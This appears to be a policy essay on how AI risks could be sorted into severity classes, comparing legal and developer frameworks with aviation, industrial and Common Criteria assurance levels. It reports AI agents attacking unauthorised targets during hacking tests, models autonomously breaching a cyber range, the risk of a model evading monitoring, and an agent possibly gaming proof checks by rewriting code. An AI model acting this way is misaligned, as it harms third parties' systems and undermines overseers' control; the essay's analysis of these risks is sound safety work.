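Lawmakers have mostly defined severity by the harm rather than by a list of functions. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a similar threshold of more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than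 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

A harm threshold like this creates only two severity classes. An incident that killed 60 people would fall in the same class as a pandemic that killed 60 million, so a severity-scaled standard would need more thresholds above the first.

Developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and destroyed $5 billion of property could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but not as severe under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says that its safeguards also cover lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

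Since nobody can observe such harms in advance, developers test for capabilities that might lead to them. OpenAI sorts these capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels similarly separate known weapons from new ones.

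Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its policy, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to create additional expected harm on a severe scale. This nominal test of capability therefore also depends on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Other schemes explicitly combine severity and likelihood. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with a response fixed in advance. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance of the same harm is unacceptable, though both would belong in the same severity class. Anyone using risk tiers to set the standard of proof would therefore have to separate severity from likelihood.

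Caputo and colleagues recommend numbers wherever the data allow them. They think hacking is a good candidate because organisations already report attacks and small AI-assisted attacks should appear before large ones. Where numbers are impossible, they would use scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it below. They would use capabilities alone only if scenarios also failed, since a capability test may miss uneven skills and gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

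Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act, can define their own tiers for each systemic risk and decide where each tier begins. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though they may also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. An assessor starts with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor then assigns each path a severity band and a likelihood band, records the evidence and assumptions, and combines the results in a report card. This approach is the closest to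 the engineer's method for the pump, with aspects in place of functions. It also requires the most judgment, and two assessors could trace quite different paths.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, calls for one public scale instead. The US standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

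The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility is in Category 1 if an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, in Category 2 if the harm would stay on the site, and in Category 3 if it would be confined to the immediate area. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly ones that often have no vaccine or treatment.

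Both scales are easier to apply than an AI scale would be, because an inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building and a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling. A model's dangerous abilities show up only when someone tests for them well, and a thief could copy the model to another building in an afternoon. The biosafety system's way of setting levels is still worth copying, because the level depends on both the microbe and what the laboratory plans to do with it.

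### GPT-6.2 Astra under several schemes

The schemes give noticeably different results for the same model. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that represented a well-protected company. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range had stronger security than the one an AI model first completed in April, and its builders had not deliberately added a way in.

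Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy cyber range on all 12 runs without human help. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

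The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber capability. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Results from one simulated company are weak evidence for the first condition but fairly good evidence for the second.

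When a class boundary depends on an undefined word such as "hardened", a developer has room to choose the class. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also found that the model could endanger real systems, but not that it could successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two firms may well have tested targets of different strength.

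| Scheme | What it measures | GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm from a single incident | Catastrophic risk if an attack without meaningful human oversight could foreseeably do more than $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Capability | Critical, the top level |
| Google DeepMind | Capability that adds to expected severe harm | Probably at the cyber level |
| EU Code | Tiers that the developer defines | Depends on the developer, but the scale must have a higher tier |
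| Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm | No tier until someone estimates the likelihood of attacks |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Severity and likelihood of each path | Several bands, one pair for each path |

SB 53 treats a cyberattack by an unsupervised model differently from one that a criminal directs closely, although the victims would suffer the same damage. Under the EU Code, a developer using OpenAI's two levels as its tiers would need a third level above Critical, because GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached Critical. Anthropic's CB levels cover only chemical and biological weapons, so they don't apply to the model's hacking.

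Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The 12 successful runs are therefore good evidence of what the model can do unrestrained, but they do not measure how many people an attack would hurt. To assign a severity class, a rater still has to decide which real networks are comparable and what would happen if an attacker controlled them.

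### Worst cases and separate pathways

If a rater takes "worst harm" literally, every capable model ends up in the top class. A model that writes software could introduce an error into a hospital's systems, and even bad travel advice could lead to disaster through an unlikely chain of events. The severity-scaled standard would then require the same level of proof for all these models, as the fixed standard it was supposed to replace did.

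OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem. Before it tracks a kind of capability closely, the company must identify a causal path to severe harm, and the harm must be something people could not already cause at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. These conditions would exclude the virologist. The fixed date also matters because, if raters compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small increases could add up to catastrophe without any single model seeming to add much.

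A better remedy is to assign a severity class to each hazard pathway, or route from the system to a particular harm, rather than to the whole model. Modest evidence could then be enough to support the claim that an agent won't corrupt spreadsheets, even if far more were required to support the claim that it won't help attack a power grid. OpenAI already distinguishes the possibility that criminals might use Astra to attack hardened systems from the possibility that Astra itself might attack systems nobody had authorised it to touch.

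The second pathway exists even before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI later built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in that exercise. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, whereas Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about the pathway's likelihood, but it doesn't lower the severity, because an unauthorised attack by Astra could do as much damage as before.

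Pathways can also interact. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring and undermine its ability to manage every other risk. A rater who looked at each pathway separately would miss this, so the class for hacking should reflect what happens if the model disables the safeguards against its other dangers, including any biological ones.

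### Access, tools and open weights

The same model can belong to different severity classes depending on how users access it. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect a special access programme for defensive work, not the default version, which would give most users much less help with an attack.

Wider access mainly makes an attack more likely. Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion. If a few vetted customers have access to the model and the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the expected yearly loss is $100,000. If anyone can use an unrestricted copy and the chance is 1 in 100, the expected yearly loss is $100 million. The second release belongs in a worse risk tier, though an attack would be equally severe in either case.

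Access can also raise the severity. One attacker might cut off one city, while hundreds of attackers with their own copies of the model might cut off many cities at once and overwhelm the repair crews. Low prices add to the problem, since 1,000 such attacks would cost about $168,000 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, although real networks with active defenders would probably be harder to break into.

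Caputo and colleagues would classify a system repeatedly, from before the first large training run until after release. The obvious times to reclassify it are after more training, new tools, wider access or a real incident. OpenAI's ratings show how quickly a classification can go out of date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had enough evidence to confirm the rating.

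Re-rating a model is of little use once its developer has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it. Users can remove the safeguards and add tools, and the developer cannot recall the copies. It therefore makes sense to give an open-weight release the severity class it would have without safeguards and with the best tools users are likely to add.

In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute later found narrower gaps, but cautioned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. If a regulator put only the most advanced closed models in the top class, a downloadable model with similar abilities might be available within a year.

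### Small harms that add up

Most of the schemes are designed for a single disaster. If an AI agent cost each of 100 million customers $20 through billing errors, the total would be $2 billion, twice SB 53's financial threshold. The losses would still fall outside the law's definition because they would not come from a single incident. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which also tends to exclude slow damage.

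Persuasion is harder to classify. OpenAI moved it out of the framework in 2025 and now addresses it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU Code, by contrast, requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Fortune (2025) cites research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model may do good as well as harm. A single conversation is unlikely to be catastrophic, so a rater would have to estimate the combined effect of millions of them.

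A scale can handle such harms by setting one threshold for a single incident and another for the yearly total. The yearly threshold would catch the billing errors, but it wouldn't help much with damage that nobody can count, such as a gradual loss of trust in news.

Risks from separate companies add up as well. If ten developers each released a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be

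$$1-0.999^{10}\approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 in 100. Caputo and colleagues object that researchers usually judge each company's process separately, although the public bears the risk from all of them. A regulator could respond by giving each developer a share of one overall risk limit. The severity class of each model would stay the same, since ten chances of a disaster do not make any one disaster worse.

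### Who assigns the class

A lower severity class requires weaker safeguards and less demanding evidence and allows an earlier release, so a developer that rates its own model has a reason to rate it leniently. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders reviews the descriptions of each threat and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

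OpenAI nevertheless gave Astra its highest rating and delayed parts of the model's development and release, which is some evidence of good faith and shows that companies don't always act out of self-interest. But a company can also keep the severity class and relax the requirements attached to it. Critics cited by Fortune objected to a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rival's conduct would not make OpenAI's model any less dangerous.

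Under the common hazard scale, developers would no longer choose the levels themselves. Federal examiners working inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models and check whether the safeguards matched the risk. This would address the conflict of interest better than self-rating does, though the examiners would need to be skilled enough to notice when a developer had tested its model half-heartedly.

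Outside raters would also face more pressure as the consequences of a top-class rating grew. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed these systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. A developer whose model was close to being banned would have a strong incentive to dispute its rating. A regulator could weaken that incentive by putting a system in the higher class whenever the developer cannot rule it out, as OpenAI did with its precautions in August. The developer could then seek a lower class through better testing.

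## Assurance levels in safety engineering and Common Criteria

The severity class that aircraft engineers assign to a failure determines how rare it must be and how carefully they must develop any software that could cause it. The probability targets come from certification guidance for large airliners, and the software levels come from DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software.

| Failure class | Worst effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
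|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Injuries or discomfort, and much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators worked out the strictest target from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed system faults to cause one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner could have about 100 different catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the limit:

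$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

They also forbid any design in which one failure alone could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### What level A demands that level C does not

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 62 for level C. Someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the objectives at level A, but only five at level C.

Level A also requires much more thorough testing. Suppose an aircraft's software should deploy the thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is idle. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. One test on the ground with the throttle idle would run the statement that deploys the reversers, and it would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.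 That takes two more tests, one in the air with the throttle idle and one on the ground with the throttle forward, and the faulty program would fail both. At this level, a decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests.

Developers of level A software must also account for any machine code the compiler adds that doesn't correspond to their source code.

### Why software has no measured failure rate

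A manufacturer can run 1,000 pumps until some break, count the failures and estimate how often a pump will fail in service. A second pump is a useful backup because the two are unlikely to wear out at the same moment. Software fails in situations that its programmers got wrong, not because it wears out, so an identical backup copy fails in the same situations.

Testing software long enough to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate is also impractical. If a program runs for $t$ hours without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/t$ per hour. To show that the rate is below $10^{-9}$, the tester would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years, but only if the test conditions matched real flights, and a significant change to the program would mean starting again.

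DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to any software level. Engineers calculate failure rates for the hardware and accept the software if its developer met the objectives for its level. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect probabilistic assessment, because the developer supports a claim about probability by showing that it followed a standard. Its weak point is that nobody has shown that software meeting the level A objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but pilots and maintenance crews deserve some of the credit.

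The standard also takes the software's requirements largely as given. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as only "major", and more thorough testing against the same requirements would not have corrected that rating.

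### Safety integrity levels in industry

Chemical plants and other industrial sites use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers assign each safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, one of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level limits how often a function that acts only in emergencies may fail when needed, or how many dangerous failures per hour a function in constant use may have.

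| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

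Suppose a reactor overheats once every 10 years, and its owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 3. If the reactor overheated only once a century, the shutdown could fail once in 200 emergencies and SIL 2 would be enough, although the explosion would be just as bad. So a SIL depends on how often the danger arises as well as on how severe it is, whereas an aircraft's software level depends mainly on severity.

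IEC 61508 has the same difficulty with software as DO-178C and handles it in much the same way. Its numerical targets apply to the whole safety function, and for the software it recommends development methods that become more rigorous at each level. It strongly recommends formal methods (specifying and checking a program mathematically) only at SIL 4. The assessor's independence also increases, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

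### The seven levels of Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, from passport chips to operating systems. A developer first writes a security target, which states what the product protects, which threats it should resist and what the developer assumes about its surroundings. The developer also chooses an evaluation assurance level (EAL), then pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product. A national certification body, usually part of a government security agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

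Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels as packages of evidence, each including more than the one below it. In the table, "semi-formal" means written in a restricted notation with defined meanings, and "formal" means written in mathematics.

| Level | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1: functionally tested | Independent tests against the specification, and a search for publicly known weaknesses | – |
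| EAL2: structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results, and an analysis of vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL3: methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail, and the source code or hardware design of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
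| EAL5: semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6: semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7: formally verified design and tested | Formal evidence that the design matches the specification, and independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

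A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation cheaply and without the developer's help. From EAL2 upwards, it needs documents that only the developer has. The attacker strength in the last column doesn't rise at every level. It is the same for EAL6 and EAL7, and the additional evidence at EAL7 concerns how well the developer designed and tested the product.

A developer can also add individual requirements to a level, and a plus sign marks the addition, as in "EAL4+". One common addition requires a procedure for fixing flaws reported after the evaluation. None of the seven levels includes this requirement, so a developer could earn an EAL7 certificate without showing that it can fix such flaws.

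Common Criteria links its levels to risk only loosely. It describes EAL1 as suitable where the threats are not serious, and EAL7 as suitable for "extremely high-risk situations" or very valuable assets. But even for a product that guards something valuable, a high level is mandatory only if a buyer or a law requires it. DO-178C, by contrast, requires an aircraft manufacturer to use level A for software that could cause a crash.

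### Why most software stops at EAL4

Common Criteria calls EAL4 the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. A developer can usually reach EAL4 by documenting a product that is already well built. EAL5 probably requires planning for the evaluation from the start. EAL6 requires a design simple enough to analyse closely, which often means rebuilding the product.

Formal proof used to take an enormous amount of work. Lim, Tu and colleagues note in *Pre-QED* (2026) that the seL4 kernel, a small program at the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. seL4 is not an EAL7 product, but its proof gives an idea of the effort EAL7 requires. According to Common Criteria, EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. One example is Fox-IT's data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

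Developers also gain little recognition abroad from a higher level. Until 2014, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Under the present rules, set out in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they normally recognize certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, a shared list of security requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as firewalls. Most other members would treat an EAL5 certificate obtained without such a profile as EAL2.

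Updates are another problem, because a certificate covers the version the laboratory examined. A developer can ask to extend it to minor changes, but a major release generally needs a new evaluation. By the time the laboratory finishes, customers may be waiting for the next version. Developers of frontier AI systems would have the same problem, since they replace their models every few months.

Chips and smart cards are the main exception, and developers often take them to EAL5 or EAL6. They account for 32.8% of all certificates, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*. A chip is small, its maker sells millions of identical copies, and a thief can attack a stolen one with laboratory equipment. Banks and passport authorities therefore ask for high levels, and a group of European countries recognises certificates at those levels for these products. Ordinary software companies have few customers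 who would pay for the extra evidence.

### The shift to protection profiles

The 2014 change was meant to make certificates easier to compare. When developers write their own security targets, two firewalls with EAL4 certificates may have passed quite different examinations. Under a protection profile, every firewall must pass the same one. According to *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia article, members' plans for the change suggested that they would abandon assurance levels.

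Making evaluations comparable also made them somewhat less thorough. The United States requires exact conformance, which means a laboratory may evaluate only what the profile covers. Developers also can't add requirements to an EAL in such an evaluation, so they would get no credit for proving more. The levels are still in the 2026 edition, according to iTeh, which sells technical standards.

An AI regulator would face a similar choice. If each developer wrote its own safety claim, reviewers could examine it in depth but would struggle to compare companies. A common set of tests would make comparison easy but might miss a danger unique to one model.

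### What a certificate shows about security

Critics usually object that EALs measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product against the developer's own security target, which may leave out the attacks that matter. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a protection profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. Those assumptions excluded criminals on the internet, and users still needed urgent security patches.

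Flaws also turn up within the area a certificate appears to cover. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in the software that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software chose the prime numbers for encryption keys from too narrow a set, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. The paper *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists ROCA among several critical flaws that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels.

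Defenders of the scheme can reply that a certificate was never meant to guarantee security, and that a buyer who reads the security target will know what the laboratory checked. There is also some evidence that this checking is useful. Janovsky and colleagues analysed certificates in bulk, matched them to a US government database of vulnerabilities, and found that some security requirements are associated with fewer vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and product simplicity may explain part of it, because a simple product is easier to certify against demanding requirements and has fewer places where bugs can occur.

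The reply is reasonable, but it leaves buyers with a lot to read. Many will take "EAL5" as a security score. A regulator that gave AI safety cases a similar grade would need to publish the claim beside it, or the public would probably make the same mistake.

### Machine-checked proofs at lower cost

Formal proof, the most expensive evidence used at these assurance levels, is becoming cheaper to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

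In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, showed that formal software verification could work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Lim and colleagues describe how the project worked:

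1. It started with fuzz harnesses, small test programs that developers had already written to feed random data to a library and watch for crashes.
2. Software turned each harness into a theorem stating that the test program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB.
3. A Claude agent wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker verified it.
4. If the agent found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.

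An agent might have cheated at the last step by rewriting a library so that it trivially could not crash, so the project penalised patches and logged and audited every one. It covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new proofs look somewhat better than they are, because they establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. Most of the new theorems show only that a test program doesn't crash, although some of these programs also check, for example, that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. The theorems cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete x86 program.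 In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this is the first such proof published.

Lim and colleagues' more serious objection is that a fuzz harness usually calls a library in only one way. In their example, the harness for a library that reads data in chunks opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. An agent can prove that this never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But a customer's program might open a 64-byte stream, read 40 bytes and then ask for another 40. Only 24 remain, and because of a bug the library reads 16 bytes of memory beyond the end. The library is therefore unsafe even though the proof is correct. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as a challenge, since these are much harder to prove.

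The old complaint about security targets also applies to formal proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a formally verified program whose own code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, but testing still found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

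So the top levels of Common Criteria are probably becoming cheaper to reach, though by less than proofs are, because an EAL7 evaluation also needs a carefully controlled development process, a simple design, repeated tests and skilled attackers. The biggest change may be for existing products. The October project worked on libraries whose developers had never planned for verification, so EAL4 may not remain the practical limit for products already on the market.

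### Why the proofs do not carry over to neural networks

An agent could perhaps prove that the software running a frontier AI model never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. But the same software can run a model that refuses to help with a pathogen and one that helps, so the proof would hold for both. The two models differ in their weights, which come from training and were not written to a specification.

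Nobody knows how to state an AI model's desired behaviour as a theorem. "The program never reads beyond the end of its memory" has an exact meaning for every possible input, but whether a model "never gives dangerous help" depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do with the answer. Translating such requirements into formal language is error-prone even for the plans of AI agents, which are more structured than open conversation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations are mostly grammatical but often get the meaning wrong.

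In 2017 a Stanford team proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took a handful of inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the team could state exactly what it should advise in a given region of the sky. A language model has billions of weights and takes text as its input, and no one can specify exactly which requests would help an attacker. Programmers also divide ordinary code into parts with separate jobs, which lets an agent prove one part at a time, but training does not reliably divide a network that way.

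Proofs are more promising for the software around a model. A developer might prove that every network request an agent makes passes through a filter, or that no user can reach the weights without permission. The survey found that monitoring agents as they act is the only approach in practical use, though it guarantees safety for only one or a few steps at a time. In one study it covers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to finish their tasks safely. A proof that every request passes through the filter would strengthen a control argument, but the developer would still need other evidence that the filter detects dangerous requests.

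## Whether severity is counted twice

For worse harms, an AI regulator could both lower the risk limit, following Clymer and colleagues, and demand more confidence, following Barrett and colleagues. The objection is that this counts the same severity twice.

Suppose an accident that would kill $N$ people happens with a yearly frequency of $f$, so that it kills $fN$ people a year on average. If the limit on $f$ is inversely proportional to $N$, the permitted average stays the same as $N$ grows, so the limit already accounts fully for the number of deaths. If the regulator also demands more confidence as $N$ grows, the developer has to reduce $f$ further. The regulator then tolerates fewer average deaths from large accidents than from small ones, without having argued that a death in a large accident matters more.

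The objection does not apply to a rule that uses severity only once. For example, the $H/(H+B)$ rule uses severity only to set the required probability of safety.

### Limits on frequency and deaths

Safety regulators often set limits with an FN curve, a graph of how frequently ($F$) a site has accidents that kill $N$ or more people. The regulator draws a line on the graph, and the site's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual formula for the line:

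$$F(N)\le\frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

On logarithmic axes the line is straight, with a slope of $-\alpha$, and $C$ sets its height. A slope of −1, which engineers call risk neutral, allows an accident that kills ten times as many people to happen a tenth as often. A slope of −2, which they call risk averse, allows it to happen only a hundredth as often.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published one point on such a line in 2001, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It classed the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE warned that the figure might not suit very different dangers, such as a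 burst dam.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, extended this point into a line with a slope of −1. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of −2 and a $C$ of 1 in 1,000.

| Deaths | HSE's point, extended at −1 | Dutch line, at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |
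| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25 billion |

HSE's line marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, while Dutch authorities may allow risks above theirs if they give reasons. But the gap between the two lines grows from 500-fold to 50,000-fold only because their slopes differ.

A slope steeper than −1 deliberately gives severity extra weight. Its supporters argue that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a committee advising US nuclear regulators proposed in 1980 a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as an exponent, that coefficient would make 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. HSE, by contrast, preferred to use the average number of deaths, and its guidance noted that research had questioned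 this kind of aversion.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, also prefer average harm, because they think FN lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which happens once in 4,000 years and kills 50 people. It averages 0.0125 deaths a year and fails HSE's test. A second plant can have accidents that kill 50, 500 or 5,000 people, and its curve just touches the extended line at each of those numbers. This plant passes, even though it averages 0.028 deaths a year, more than twice as many as the first.

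Severity can also affect how much an operator must spend on precautions. British operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In its guidance, HSE assumed that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk, perhaps up to 10. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that this judgment should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A regulator that wants to count severity only once therefore has to check the cost test as well as the limit and the confidence level.

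### A worked example

Suppose a developer's belief about the yearly frequency of an accident is lognormal, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. This means the developer thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true frequency is within a factor of ten of their median estimate. The regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| What must be within the limit | Multiple of the median | Highest median that passes |
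|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 95th percentile (95% confidence) | 44 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 99.9th percentile (99.9% confidence) | 1,230 | 1 in 12.3 million |

Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore means the median must fall by a factor of 28. If the regulator does this because the accident would kill 100 times as many people, and also cuts the limit a hundredfold, the median must fall by a factor of 2,800. A slope of about −1.7 would have the same effect. The regulator could therefore describe its limits as risk neutral and still have a strongly risk-averse policy.

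On the expected-value view, a board that holds this belief should use the mean as the chance of an accident next year and multiply it by the harm, without demanding any further confidence. The mean is 14 times the median because it already includes the possibility that the true frequency is much higher than the middle estimate. At 95% confidence the mean is only about a third of the limit, and at 99.9% it is about 1/87 of it.

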